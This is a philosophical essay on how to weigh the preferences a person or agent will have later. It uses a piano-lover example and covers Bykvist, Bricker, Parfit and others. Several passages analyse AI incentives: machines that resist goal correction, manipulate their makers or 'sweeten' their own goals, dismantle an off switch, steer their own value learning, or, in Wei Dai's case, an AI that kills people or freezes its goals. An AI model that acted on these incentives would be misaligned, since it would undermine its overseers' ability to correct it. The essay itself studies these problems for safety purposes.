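Taking the job and then moving to the country is the only plan that passes this test. Judged by the wants she would have after working on the farm, it totals 5 + 9 = 14, while a summer at home followed by the country totals 12, and the plans that end in the city total less. Staying at home fails because it leaves her a city lover, and by a city lover's standard, taking the job and then moving to the city would be better. Her later self will carry out the plan that passes because it was chosen by that self's standard.

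The test also rejects the piano lover's pill, which seems right. Someone content with anything values every possible tomorrow at 14, so by her standard it would have been better to practise today, for a total of 4 + 14 = 18. Buying paints passes, with 11 against 6 for practising. Unfortunately, the hypnosis also passes, because a lasting love of the piano makes it worth 13, against 12 for practising and 2 for the paints. With two fixed points, she needs some way to choose between them. If she takes the one with the higher total, she is comparing 13 with 11 by the own-time rule, and she chooses the hypnosis again.

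Sometimes there is no fixed point. The philosopher Krister Bykvist describes a person who will prefer being single if she marries and being married if she doesn't. With the numbers that *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (Bykvist 2007) gives for a case of this type, she would value marriage at −2 and single life at 0 if she married, and marriage at 8 and single life at 6 if she stayed single. If she revised the forecast of her wants to match her latest decision, she would never stop changing her mind. Farquhar and colleagues warn of a related problem in machines. If the fixed path depends on the machine's current policy, the usual guarantees that its training will settle on an answer no longer apply.

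### When every option changes what one will want

Bykvist's other main example is a philosopher who must either take a teaching post in Oxford or move to Sweden as a professional folk fiddler. He will come to prefer whichever life he chooses. Both lives are fixed points, and neither leaves his wants unchanged.

Having a child raises the same difficulty, even though one can always decline to have one. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, imagines someone who has close friends, helps to run an evening club for cognitively disabled adults, and prefers that life to a parent's. If he adopted a child, he would come to love it and prefer being a parent. Adoption is the worse choice by the preferences he would have if he stayed child-free, however happy he would be as a father, but the better choice by those he would have as a parent. Staying child-free would also shape what he wants,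 through twenty more years of friends and evening clubs, so it is not neutral even if we call it "inaction". Asking which set of preferences he would rather have may not settle the matter, because Pettigrew notes that this preference tends to change along with the others. He would now rather be someone who puts his friends first, but as a father he would be glad not to be that person.

Bykvist's solution is to judge each life only by the attitude the person would have while leading it, which applies the own-time rule to whole lives. He thinks that how you would feel about a life if you were not leading it is irrelevant to how good that life is for you. McKerlie (2007), in comments on Bykvist's *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006), agrees in broad terms that the prudent choice is to create the future self with the higher well-being. This approach gives an answer whenever the selves' attitudes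 are comparable, but one of Bykvist's cases shows how extreme that answer can be.

| | Value she gives to life A | Value she gives to life B |
|---|---|---|
| If she leads life A | 0 | −2 |
| If she leads life B | 8 | 6 |

She prefers A to B whichever life she leads, so she would choose A if her preferences from either life were held fixed. Bykvist's rule picks B, because she would give A a 0 while living it and B a 6 while living it. B scores higher only because living it makes her value both lives more highly. Carroll and colleagues note that the own-time rule can likewise pass over a policy that ranks first under every possible motivation.

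They also define an objective that could not do this. It admits a policy π only if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π₀) for every motivation θ that the person could come to have,

where π₀ is the policy of doing nothing and EU_θ is expected utility by θ. Among the policies that pass, the agent must choose one that it can't improve by the lights of one motivation without making it worse by another's. Influence is then allowed if nobody the person might become would object to it. This is attractive for an assistant working on somebody else's behalf. As a rule for one's own life it is very cautious, because the child-free self objects to adoption and that is enough to forbid it.

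### Compensation for a change of values

Armstrong tries to remove the incentive without choosing a path. His agent maximises u until a signal tells it to maximise v. The signal almost always gets through, but has a tiny chance of failing for good. When it gets through, the agent's utility function becomes

v − E(v | u→v) + E(u | u→u),

plus a constant left over from earlier changes. The first correction takes away everything the agent expects to gain by its new function once the change has happened. The second pays it what it would have expected by its old function if the change had failed. Before the change, then, nothing it does to v can bring it any profit. Armstrong proves that the agent acts as a pure maximiser of u until the change and a pure maximiser of v afterwards, and gains nothing by blocking the change or encouraging it.

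Suppose the piano lover would play all day tomorrow if her love of the piano never faded. Let that day be worth 10 if she touches the piano today and 8 if she doesn't.

| Option | Today | Tomorrow, by the motivation she will have | Tomorrow, if her present motivation never changed | Compensated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practise | 4 | 2 | 10 | 14 |
| Lock in today's taste | 3 | 10 | 10 | 13 |
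| Buy paints | 1 | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| Take the pill | 0 | 14 | 8 | 8 |

The first correction cancels the pill's 14 units of contentment, so the pill ranks last. Hypnosis no longer beats practising, because she would be credited with a day of wholehearted playing anyway. But the correction also cancels the painter's 10 units, so she practises, and tomorrow she will want to paint and have no paints.

Being indifferent to a change is therefore quite different from serving the motivation that follows it. Armstrong notes that his agent will sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain now, which he regards as a consequence of the design that may still be undesirable. The piano lover, for example, would sell her easel for one more minute at the keyboard. An indifferent agent also doesn't protect the process by which its values change. In Armstrong's earlier work on machines that are indifferent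 to being switched off, such a machine has no reason to disable its off switch, but it might dismantle the switch for parts. The indifferent agent also fails plan agreement, because it plans as if it will keep maximising u and then doesn't.

The second correction could instead be tomorrow's expected value, judged by the agent's default motivation and assuming her wants follow their default path. Buying paints would then total 1 + 10 = 11 and the pill at most 2, so she would serve the painter and have no use for the pill. But this is the fixed-path rule with the forecast fixed as well as the score, and she would have to decide what the default was.

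### Later wants as evidence

Daniel Dewey's value learner, proposed in 2011, starts from a different idea. The agent has a single utility function but does not know what it is, and what it experiences is evidence. If h is a possible history of its life, it maximises

Σₕ P(h | a) Σᵤ P(u | h) u(h).

A value learner judges each history by the utility functions that would seem probable at the end of that history. The online essay *Value learners & wireheading* illustrates this with a drone that has to deliver a sandwich to its owner, who may be at home or at work. If the drone judges by its present mixture of the two goals, finding out where the owner is would waste effort, since both destinations are equally good. It has a reason to look only if it judges by the goal it will have after looking. The essay also observes that the inner sum is a function of h, so one unchanging function can replace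 the mixture, as with Hibbard's pool of utility functions. A perfect value learner will therefore carry out its plans.

Whether an agent gains by steering what it learns depends on P(u | h). In Armstrong's example, a machine thinks it equally likely that cakes are good or that deaths are good. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, each worth 1 if good, and it can ask which is good. Asking is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2, and not asking is worth ½ × 3 = 1.5, so it asks. Suppose instead that it can predict the answer will be "cake", but its values will stay evenly split until it hears the answer. Asking is then worth only 1, less than the 1.5 it expects from not asking, so it prefers not to ask.

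The fault is that the machine foresees the evidence without yet believing it. A first condition to rule this out is that no action changes the expected probability of any utility function:

E[P(u | a)] = P(u) for every u and a.

Armstrong calls this "conservation of expected ethics", and shows that it is not enough. Suppose the machine can make three of one thing and one of the other, and will find out which is which before it acts. If it doesn't ask, it will make three of the easy thing, with an even chance of being right, which is worth 1.5. If it does ask, a reliable source will tell it that the hard thing is the right one, so it will make one of that, worth 1. It avoids asking, although asking leaves the average probability of each answer at one half. The condition must therefore hold given any fact f as well:

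E[P(u | f, a)] = P(u | f).

An agent that meets this stronger condition gains nothing from steering its values, but it can still gain from learning them, because knowing them helps it make better decisions. Armstrong was unsure how to build such an agent and whether the condition was too strong to be useful.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) draws a similar distinction. A learning process is unriggable if the agent cannot push it towards a utility function it prefers, and uninfluenceable if what the agent learns depends only on the environment. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an agent can still manipulate some unriggable ones. Suppose the piano lover doesn't know whether she will want to paint or dance tomorrow, and must buy paints or dancing shoes today. The right purchase is worth 10 and the wrong one nothing, so a guess is worth 5 on average. A reliable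 test that lowers her utility by 1 would still leave her with 9, so she should take it. But if her way of learning let a coin toss settle what she wants, she would toss the coin instead and expect 10. She has not rigged the process, because the toss favours neither answer, but its result is unrelated to what she will want, so she will buy the wrong thing half the time.

This is a good account of wants that an agent has yet to discover. It fits badly with wants that change. If tomorrow's love of painting were evidence about one timeless utility function, the piano lover, who knows that it is coming, should already believe that painting is what matters and stop playing today. She can avoid this by letting the unknown be a whole path D, with the piano on day one and something else on day two. If no action affects the probability of any path, she maximises

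Σ_D P(D) Σₜ u(xₜ(a), Dₜ),

which is the fixed-path rule for someone unsure of her path. The pill gains her nothing, because a contentment that she has produced herself is not evidence of anything.

The problem of steering returns if the evidence comes from people the agent can influence. *Value learners & wireheading* suggests asking whether the agent would expect to gain by pressing a magic button that rewrote those people's brains. If it would, the design has a problem. The essay proposes having the agent predict updates to its values with a model that leaves out its own influence on them. The model doesn't need to be accurate. The essay calls this a strange kind of doublethink, but says it somewhat resembles how people reason about moral information.

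### Combining the utility functions one expects to have

The philosopher Simon Goldstein makes a more direct attempt to count later motivations. Goldstein, in *Aggregating Utilities for Corrigible AI [Feedback Draft]*, applies Pettigrew's average over selves to machines whose makers may want to correct their goals. If u₀ is the present utility function and u₁ the one the machine will have in state s, it maximises

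Σₛ P(s | a) [αu₀(s) + (1 − α)u₁(s)].

In his example, a machine that values each paperclip at 1 has made 500. It can keep its goal and make 500 more, or accept a new goal, under which each staple is worth 10, and make 500 staples. By its present goal, accepting is worth 500 and refusing is worth 1,000, so an ordinary machine refuses. If the machine gives its present and new goals equal weight, accepting is worth (500 + 5,000)/2 = 2,750, and it lets its makers change it.

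But the machine accepts only because the new goal values staples so highly. It would refuse unless a staple were worth more than 3. If a staple were worth 1, for example, accepting would score only 500. Goldstein recognises that makers would have to "sweeten" the new goal in this way, and that the machine would then have a reason to sweeten its own goals or manipulate people into doing it. The average also fails plan agreement, because Goldstein assumes that the later machine gives no weight to its old goal. Before the change, the machine values a paperclip at ½ and a staple at 5, so it would like its later self to give up one staple for a hundred paperclips, but the later self would not give up a staple for any number of paperclips.

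Goldstein's first remedy is to give less weight to sweeter goals. The machine is indifferent when 500α + 5,000(1 − α) = 1,000, which gives the new goal a weight of 1/9. If each staple were worth 100, the weight would be 1/99. These weights remove the gain from sweetening by offsetting however much the later self cares, so the machine has no more reason to provide for a strong later want than for a weak one. Goldstein also quotes Pettigrew's suggestion that selves should count for less the further their values are from present ones. That would protect the piano lover from the pill, but it would also count against the painter, whose arrival she did nothing to bring about.

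His second remedy is to count later goals only when the change takes little effort, and to judge every other action by the present goal alone. People could then make it easy for a machine to accept a correction and hard for it to engineer one. As Goldstein says, this won't work for a machine that can easily modify itself, and many small manipulations might each fall below the effort threshold. The remedy works even less well for people, because swallowing a pill takes no more effort than anything on the piano lover's list.

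Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* avoids averaging by giving a machine five separate utility functions in strict order of priority. Deference to humans comes first and success at the task comes last, so no amount of task reward can make up for a loss of deference. Making the task more rewarding would therefore gain the machine nothing of higher priority. This order protects people's control over the machine, but it does not require the machine to prepare for the goals they may give it next.

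For that, the machine needs the average but not the power to shift it. A commenter on Goldstein's draft describes the agent as having a probability distribution over what people will ask for at different times, and Goldstein agrees. Let P₀(uₜ = u) be the chance that they would ask for u at time t if the machine did nothing to influence them, and let the machine maximise

Σₜ wₜ Σᵤ P₀(uₜ = u) u(xₜ(a)),

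forecasting its own later conduct from the same chances. If its makers are 70 per cent likely to want staples next week, it will lay in some wire of the right gauge today, and it has nothing to gain by talking them into it. P₀ is another path held fixed, so it works best where the machine's ordinary work has little effect on what its makers want. If they have come to rely on the machine for advice about what to make, nobody may be able to say what they would have asked for without it.

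## Does rationality require serving the motivations one will have later?

The makers of a machine can decide that it should provide for goals they may give it later, but nobody can decide this for a student who expects to want a steady income at forty. If she doesn't prepare for that want because she doesn't care about it now, she may be reasoning badly, or she may have different priorities from a more cautious person.

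Philosophers call a reason prudential if it comes from a person's own future good. A smoker with no desire to quit seems to have such a reason to quit. *Are prudential reasons just moral reasons?* (Blog of the APA, 2024) explains that philosophers disagree about whether these reasons exist apart from a person's desires and from morality.

### Reasons without dates

Thomas Nagel defended prudential reasons in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). If someone will be in Italy next year and will then have a reason to speak Italian, Nagel thinks she has a reason to start learning it now. The reason isn't tied to a particular time, so it favours anything that would help her speak Italian there, whenever she does it. She has this reason even if she doesn't yet want to learn. If she recognises it and enrols in a class, we can say that she desired to, but the desire came from recognising the reason.

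Nagel's main argument is that the rival view, on which a person's reasons come from her present desires, has absurd consequences. Duncan MacIntosh (2001) lists them in *Prudence and the Reasons of Rational Persons*. A person could have reason to prepare for something she will later have reason not to do. She could have no reason to prepare for something she knows she will want. She could have reason to do something today that she will have reason to undo tomorrow. Nagel thinks that anyone who reasons like this treats her future self as less real than her present one.

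Nagel gives the example of a short-lived desire to eat a persimmon tomorrow, which he considers clearly irrational. *A defense of humeanism from Nagel's persimmon* explains why the example is awkward for defenders of the rival view, often called Humeans after David Hume. They can't dismiss all present desires about the future, because they rely on such desires to explain why people save and plan.

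They could answer that some desires are conditional on their own persistence. Bricker's *Prudence* (1980) describes a diner who wants dessert after his meal but will be too full to want it by then. If he wants dessert only if he will still want it, he does not now prefer a future in which he gets it unwanted, so his present and later selves do not disagree. Most appetites for food, including the appetite for persimmons, are probably like this. The reply doesn't help with unconditional desires.

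Nagel also appeals to the unity of a person. The student's later self is as much a part of her life as her present self, so the later self's interests seem to be hers already. Adrian Piper objects in *Nagel's Internalism* that people can change their minds about centrally important matters and remain the same people. The student and the forty-year-old can therefore be one person with different interests.

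Piper nevertheless agrees with Nagel that planning doesn't require a present desire. In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, her example is someone who wants to go to bed at nine but knows that at nine she will want to watch *Star Trek*. Knowing this is enough to move her to plan now, either to satisfy the later desire or to frustrate it. That seems plausible, but it doesn't settle which she should do.

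### Parfit's comparison of "I" and "now"

In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) criticises the self-interest theory, according to which each person has most reason to do whatever is best for her own life as a whole. Under this theory, a person may favour herself over other people but may not favour the present over other times. Parfit argues that these two claims are hard to defend together.

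1. A self-interest theorist must hold that a reason can apply to one person and not to others. Otherwise everyone would have as much reason to promote your interests as you do, and the theory would turn into impartial benevolence.
2. Anyone deciding what to do is asking "What should I do now?" The word "now" picks out a time just as "I" picks out a person.
3. So if a reason can apply to one person only, it can also apply to that person at one time only.

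Parfit's alternative is the present-aim theory, on which a person has most reason to do what would best fulfil her present desires. He prefers a critical version, which can reject some desires as irrational and require others. It could require her to care equally about all parts of her life, though this concern need not outweigh everything else she cares about. The argument does not refute Nagel's 1970 position, because Nagel then denied that reasons could be relative to persons at all. According to Parfit, Nagel later changed his mind.

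David Brink defends the self-interest theory by arguing that I am compensated when I make a sacrifice for my own later benefit, but may get nothing back when I make one for yours. Dale Dorsey, in *Should We Delay Gratification?*, replies that this begs the question. A later benefit fully compensates for an equal present loss only if the two count equally, which is the point in dispute. Dorsey agrees that they count equally, but thinks the view needs a better argument.

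Christine Korsgaard gives a more promising reply in *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*. She argues that a person has to think of herself as a single agent for practical reasons, because she must settle the conflicts among her motives in order to act. Most of what people do takes time, so the student can't be an agent only for a moment. This is a real difference between "now" and "I", and it gives her a reason to cooperate with later selves on projects they share, but less reason to help them with projects she rejects.

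Parfit's other main argument concerns past desires. He imagines that for fifty years he wants Venice to be saved and wants to help save it, whether or not he goes on wanting this. He pays into a fund every year until a new passion takes over and he stops caring about Venice. If it makes no difference when someone has a desire, those fifty years could outweigh everything he will want in his few remaining years, and it would be irrational for him to stop paying. Parfit expects most people to find this hard to believe. But a theorist who lets him ignore desires because they are past has to explain why he can't also ignore desires because they are in the future.

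The obvious explanation is that a later self can still be disappointed and an earlier one can't. This seems right for the piano lover, whose later self will miss the paints, but it doesn't cover wants about things the later self will never hear of.

### MacIntosh's rules for changing one's values

MacIntosh thinks that reasons do come from present desires and that Nagel's absurdities do not follow. Wanting something is a reason to do whatever makes it more likely, which can include changing the want itself. This gives him rules for when a rational agent may change her values:

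- She must keep a value if keeping it makes its object more likely. This is the usual case, because people pursue what they want.
- She must replace it if replacing it makes its object more likely.
- She may do either if it makes no difference.

In an earlier paper, *Persons and the Satisfaction of Preferences* (1993), MacIntosh imagines someone who wants as many of a neighbour's marbles as possible. The neighbour will give her five if she comes to want exactly five, and otherwise none. MacIntosh thinks she should change what she wants, even if the neighbour's condition is instead that she come to hate marbles. She would then wish she had none, but she now wants marbles, not later satisfaction. The third rule applies to a peach collector whose peaches have rotted and can't be replaced because peaches are extinct. Since he can do nothing to bring them back, he is free to take up philosophy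 instead.

In all these cases, the old value required or permitted the new one, so MacIntosh sees no conflict between them. The harder case is an unchosen change, such as when growing older will replace one value with an incompatible one. MacIntosh thinks the person should pursue the old value until the change and the new one afterwards, so she is never bound by both. She can still have reasons to prepare. She may already want her later wants satisfied, or she may need to satisfy them to get something she wants now, like a writer who buys food for tomorrow although he is not hungry. She may also have to plan around them. Someone who wants a demanding career but expects to want children may do better to train for an easier one that she will be able to keep.

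Under the present-motivation rule, the piano lover has no reason to buy paints if she doesn't care today how she will feel tomorrow, when she will want to paint. If hypnosis is available, she should use it to preserve her love of the piano, since MacIntosh holds that someone who would otherwise lose a value should reinforce it. The rule avoids some of Nagel's absurdities. For example, she has no reason to take her easel to the dump if she knows she will fetch it back tomorrow. But she does have a reason to burn it if that would make her play the piano tomorrow instead of painting.

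MacIntosh is right that two opposing values never bind her at the same time. But this follows from the assumption that only present values bind, which Nagel denies. Her earlier and later selves still want the same day to go differently, and the rules allow the earlier self to force her choice on the later one.

MacIntosh raises another difficulty in a footnote to the 2001 paper. Once age has changed someone's values, perhaps she should still act on the old ones, since they were the last she held rationally. But then adults would be bound by childhood ambitions that merely faded. If she should act on the new values instead, whether she acquired them rationally no longer matters to her choices. MacIntosh calls this a big issue and leaves it open.

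MacIntosh also argues that prudence cannot always be rational. A person may prefer films to a house now but prefer the house at fifty. To choose by both preferences, she would have to rank films above the house and the house above films. This is a problem only if we know nothing about how strong the preferences are. If she prefers films by 4 units now and will prefer the house by 10 later, giving the two selves equal weight favors the house by 6. This involves no contradiction, though it requires a common scale, such as the one Pettigrew proposes.

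### Bricker's timeless preferences

Bricker combines preferences in this way. He holds that a prudent person acts to get what she wants, has wanted or will want. He does not ask whether prudence is rational, so his theory describes what prudence is without requiring anyone to be prudent.

At each moment of her life, a person gives some utility to every life she could have led. Bricker averages these utilities over her lifetime to get what he calls her timeless utility for each life. He uses the average because a total can rank a life higher just because it is longer. Suppose a man with incurable cancer can die at 50 or live one more miserable year. Every year, he values the shorter life at 101 and the longer one at 100. The totals are 50 × 101 = 5,050 for the shorter life and 51 × 100 = 5,100 for the longer, although he has always preferred the shorter. The averages are 101 and 100, so the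 shorter life ranks higher.

Bricker's theory also counts past preferences. He imagines a writer who has lived for posthumous fame and finishes his masterpiece just as he falls fatally ill. At the last moment the writer stops caring about fame and would rather not publish. In his youth he would have refused to leave the decision to a changed later self, so his earlier desire was unconditional, and Bricker thinks it should have some weight. Parfit's Venice example makes counting past preferences look like a weakness of the theory. Bricker mentions that the theory could easily be adapted to count only present and future ones.

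The choice itself may determine what a person will want. Let U_w(v) be the timeless utility that she gives to life v if she actually leads life w. Bricker compares two tests for whether w is the prudent life:

- Analysis 1: U_w(w) ≥ U_w(v) for every available life v.
- Analysis 2: U_w(w) ≥ U_v(v) for every available life v.

Under Analysis 1, she judges all lives by the preferences she has in the life she leads, which is the fixed-point test applied to whole lives. Bricker objects by imagining a pill that would make her the willing slave of a cruel master. She would be miserable, but the pill would also make her prefer whatever actually happens to anything else that might have happened. The utilities might be as follows.

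| | Value she gives to life with the pill | Value she gives to life without it |
|---|---|---|
| If she takes the pill | −10 | −20 |
| If she does not | −30 | 5 |

Both lives pass Analysis 1, because she prefers whichever one she leads. Only the life without the pill passes Analysis 2, since 5 is more than −10.

Bricker therefore accepts Analysis 2, which is close to Bykvist's rule. One of his examples is a philosopher who can teach in rural Wyoming or drive a taxi in New York. The philosopher hates the idea of country life, but if he moved he would come to love it and be far more satisfied than he would be driving a taxi. Bricker thinks he should move to Wyoming.

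Expecting to be glad of a choice is not always a good reason to make it. *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (Elizabeth Harman, 2009) contrasts someone choosing a job that leaves time for family with parents deciding whether their deaf baby should have a cochlear implant. Parents who refuse the implant may well later be glad they did, because they will love the child as he is, but this seems a poor reason to refuse it.

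Analysis 2 also seems to imply that a person should take a complacency pill that would leave her satisfied with her life whatever happened. To avoid this, Bricker considers letting all the people she might have become vote on each life, since most of them would despise the pill. He rejects this because some of those possible people made every mistake they could, and he sees no reason to care what they think. He answers instead that such a sharp break in someone's preferences amounts to death, so the satisfied person afterwards would not be her.

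This answer works less well if she takes the pill in tiny doses over twenty years, with no sharp break. The Wyoming philosopher's tastes also change extensively. A more important difference may be that he will be satisfied because of what his life in Wyoming is like, whereas she would be satisfied with anything.

### When changing a want is not a defect

Bricker counts changing one's wants to fit the world as part of prudence, along with changing the world to fit one's wants. A consistently motivated agent, by contrast, gains nothing from changing its later motivations. Some everyday changes in motivation suggest that consistent motivation is too strict as a general standard of rationality.

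An addict might value an evening without the drug at 8 if she has no craving, an evening on the drug at 3, and an evening of resisting a craving at −5. A treatment that ends the craving raises the value of her evening from 3 to 8, according to a ranking she has had all along. Her craving, like hunger, is part of her situation, so curing it does not change her motivation and there is no alteration incentive.

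Some addicts do not want to be cured. A commenter on Wei Dai's online essay *The Preference Utilitarian’s Time Inconsistency Problem* describes a friend who knew that heroin was slowly killing him but didn't care as long as he could get more. Treatment would replace what such a person wants, and the fixed-path rule would count against treating him if he would otherwise stay addicted. Most people would still want him treated. To justify treatment, they would have to appeal to what he wanted before heroin, as Bricker might, or to what is good for him regardless of what he wants.

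Suppose someone is bored by opera but would love it after a month of listening. She would lose 4 units of utility during the month and gain 30 from her new taste. She gains overall only because her taste changes, so she has an alteration incentive. It seems better to accept this conclusion, and to ask how much the change interferes with her other wants, than to say that she really wants enjoyment and that a taste for opera is a means to it. The complacency pill is a means to enjoyment too. Learning to like opera takes up some evenings, while the pill would deprive the piano lover of both today's playing and tomorrow's painting.

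Giving up a want because it can't be met is more troubling. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour, Jon Elster called the result an adaptive preference. He distinguished this adjustment, which happens unnoticed, from deliberately shaping one's wants to fit one's circumstances. He worried that it makes people's satisfaction of their wants a poor measure of how good a society is. If women who are barred from university stop wanting to go, the ban will seem to do them no harm.

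The own-time rule counts this adjustment as an improvement, because a woman who no longer wants to study is no longer frustrated. Under MacIntosh's rules, whether she may adjust depends on whether she can still improve her chances. Suppose that studying is worth 100 to her, and that joining a campaign is worth −3 in itself but gives her a 5 per cent chance of being admitted. By her present wants, campaigning is worth 0.05 × 100 − 3 = 2. If she stopped wanting to study she would not campaign, so she must keep the want. Once nothing she does can help, she may let it go, like the peach collector. The fox's mistake may have been to give up too soon. People who would find it a relief to stop wanting something have a motive to underestimate their chances of getting it.

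One of Wei Dai's commenters sees many more books on dieting and managing money than on learning to be content with being fat or poor, and concludes that people generally prefer changes to their wants that serve their long-term interests.

### A foreseen desire to kill

Suppose again that someone is going to rewire your brain tonight to make you want to commit mass murder. Tomorrow you will value a killing spree at 20 and an ordinary day at 0, and buying knives today lowers your utility by 1. Because someone else is doing the rewiring, the murderous desire is on your default path. By the fixed-path rule, buying knives is worth −1 + 20 = 19. You would have no alteration incentive, and tomorrow you would gladly carry out the plan. You would therefore be consistently motivated by the definition used so far, but that can't be enough to make buying the knives rational, let alone decent.

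One possible explanation is that your later desire gives you a reason to buy knives, but the victims' lives matter far more. To test this without victims, suppose the rewiring will instead make you want to burn every letter and photograph you own. You would probably hide them tonight rather than buy matches, so harm to other people can't be the whole explanation.

Averaging over selves does not reliably give the right answer either. Suppose you value a life that includes the killings at −50 a year for ten years and then, after the rewiring, at 20 a year for forty, while an ordinary life is worth 0 to you throughout. The murderous life averages (−500 + 800)/50 = 6, so it counts as more prudent. Bricker could accept this, because he does not hold that people should always be prudent. MacIntosh's rules give the right answer here, that you should try to prevent the change or guard against it,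 but they also imply that the piano lover should guard against becoming a painter.

Parfit's discussion of values suggests a way to separate these cases. In an example he takes from Nagel, a young man values sex, spontaneity and frequent risks, but expects to value security, status and wealth in twenty years. Nagel thought the young man could either treat both sets of values as preferences and keep a respectable career open, or judge his later values worthless and give them no weight. Parfit argues that someone who thinks values can be better or worse justified can't give equal weight to values he now finds contemptible.

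This seems the best account of the murder case. Your belief that killing is wrong differs from a taste such as preferring the piano, so you need not give weight to the opposite belief just because you will later hold it. The piano lover does not think painting is worthless, so she can serve her later desire to paint without going against anything she believes. Nagel could agree, because timeless reasons need not favour everything a person will ever desire.

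But the young man may be the one who is mistaken. Parfit replies that if the young man expects to grow wiser and knows what he will then think, he has in effect already changed his mind. If he expects the change to be a corruption, he has no reason to defer to his later view. Someone may still object that it is arrogant for him to trust his present judgement. Parfit answers that this doubt applies equally to trusting his own judgement over other people's, so it may give him a reason to listen to everyone who is as likely to be right as he is, but no special reason to listen to his later self.

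The young man could also provide for his later self without endorsing what that self will value. *How should we treat our future selves?* defends an obligation to preserve one's future agency by avoiding choices that would jeopardise what a person needs to live by any set of principles. On these grounds, he could look after his health and stay out of debt while still signing petitions that his older self will find embarrassing. This obligation still needs an exception for the murder case, because freedom of movement would also help someone commit murder.

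### Whose preferences count, and when

Wei Dai raises the same problem for preference utilitarianism, the view that we should satisfy everyone's preferences as far as possible. Another writer asked in 2007 whether it might be easier to change people's preferences than the universe. Wei Dai imagines a superintelligent AI that ranks possible histories by adding up the utilities of everyone who exists in them. The AI might kill everyone alive and create people who are easier to satisfy, or persuade us to be content with things as they are.

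To prevent this, its makers could have it count only the people who exist at the time of each decision. But people are born and die, so its goal would keep changing. Suppose that two people alive today want a valley to be forest and one wants it to be farmland, both now and in the next generation. Each gets 1 unit of utility per generation when the valley is as they want. The next generation will consist of three people who want farmland. If the AI keeps its changing goal, it will plant forest now and clear it later. By the preferences of people alive today, that is worth 2 + 1 = 3, while permanent forest is worth 2 + 2 = 4. So the AI has a reason to rewrite itself now to count only today's three people forever.

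It will then stick to its plans, but the people of the next generation will live in a forest that none of them wants. Wei Dai doubts that a utilitarian would want the people alive at an arbitrary date to decide the whole future. One commenter replies that many people alive today care about those who will come after them. This helps later people only to the extent that today's people care about them.

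Another commenter objects that an AI with a changing utility function would freeze it in this way only if someone had programmed the AI badly, because the frozen function values the future differently from the changing one. The objection holds for an AI that judges each generation by that generation's preferences. But such an AI again has a reason to change who is in each generation and what they want.

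Wei Dai considers an approach from Robin Hanson that takes into account everyone who has lived, will live or could have lived, but it is unclear how much weight each person should get. Another commenter points out that giving equal weight to every logically possible utility function achieves nothing, because each has an exact opposite that cancels it.

The AI could instead follow a version of the fixed-path rule and count the people who would live at each date if it did not interfere. But if an AI were powerful enough to shape the whole future, almost everything it did would affect who is born, so it would often serve people who never exist.
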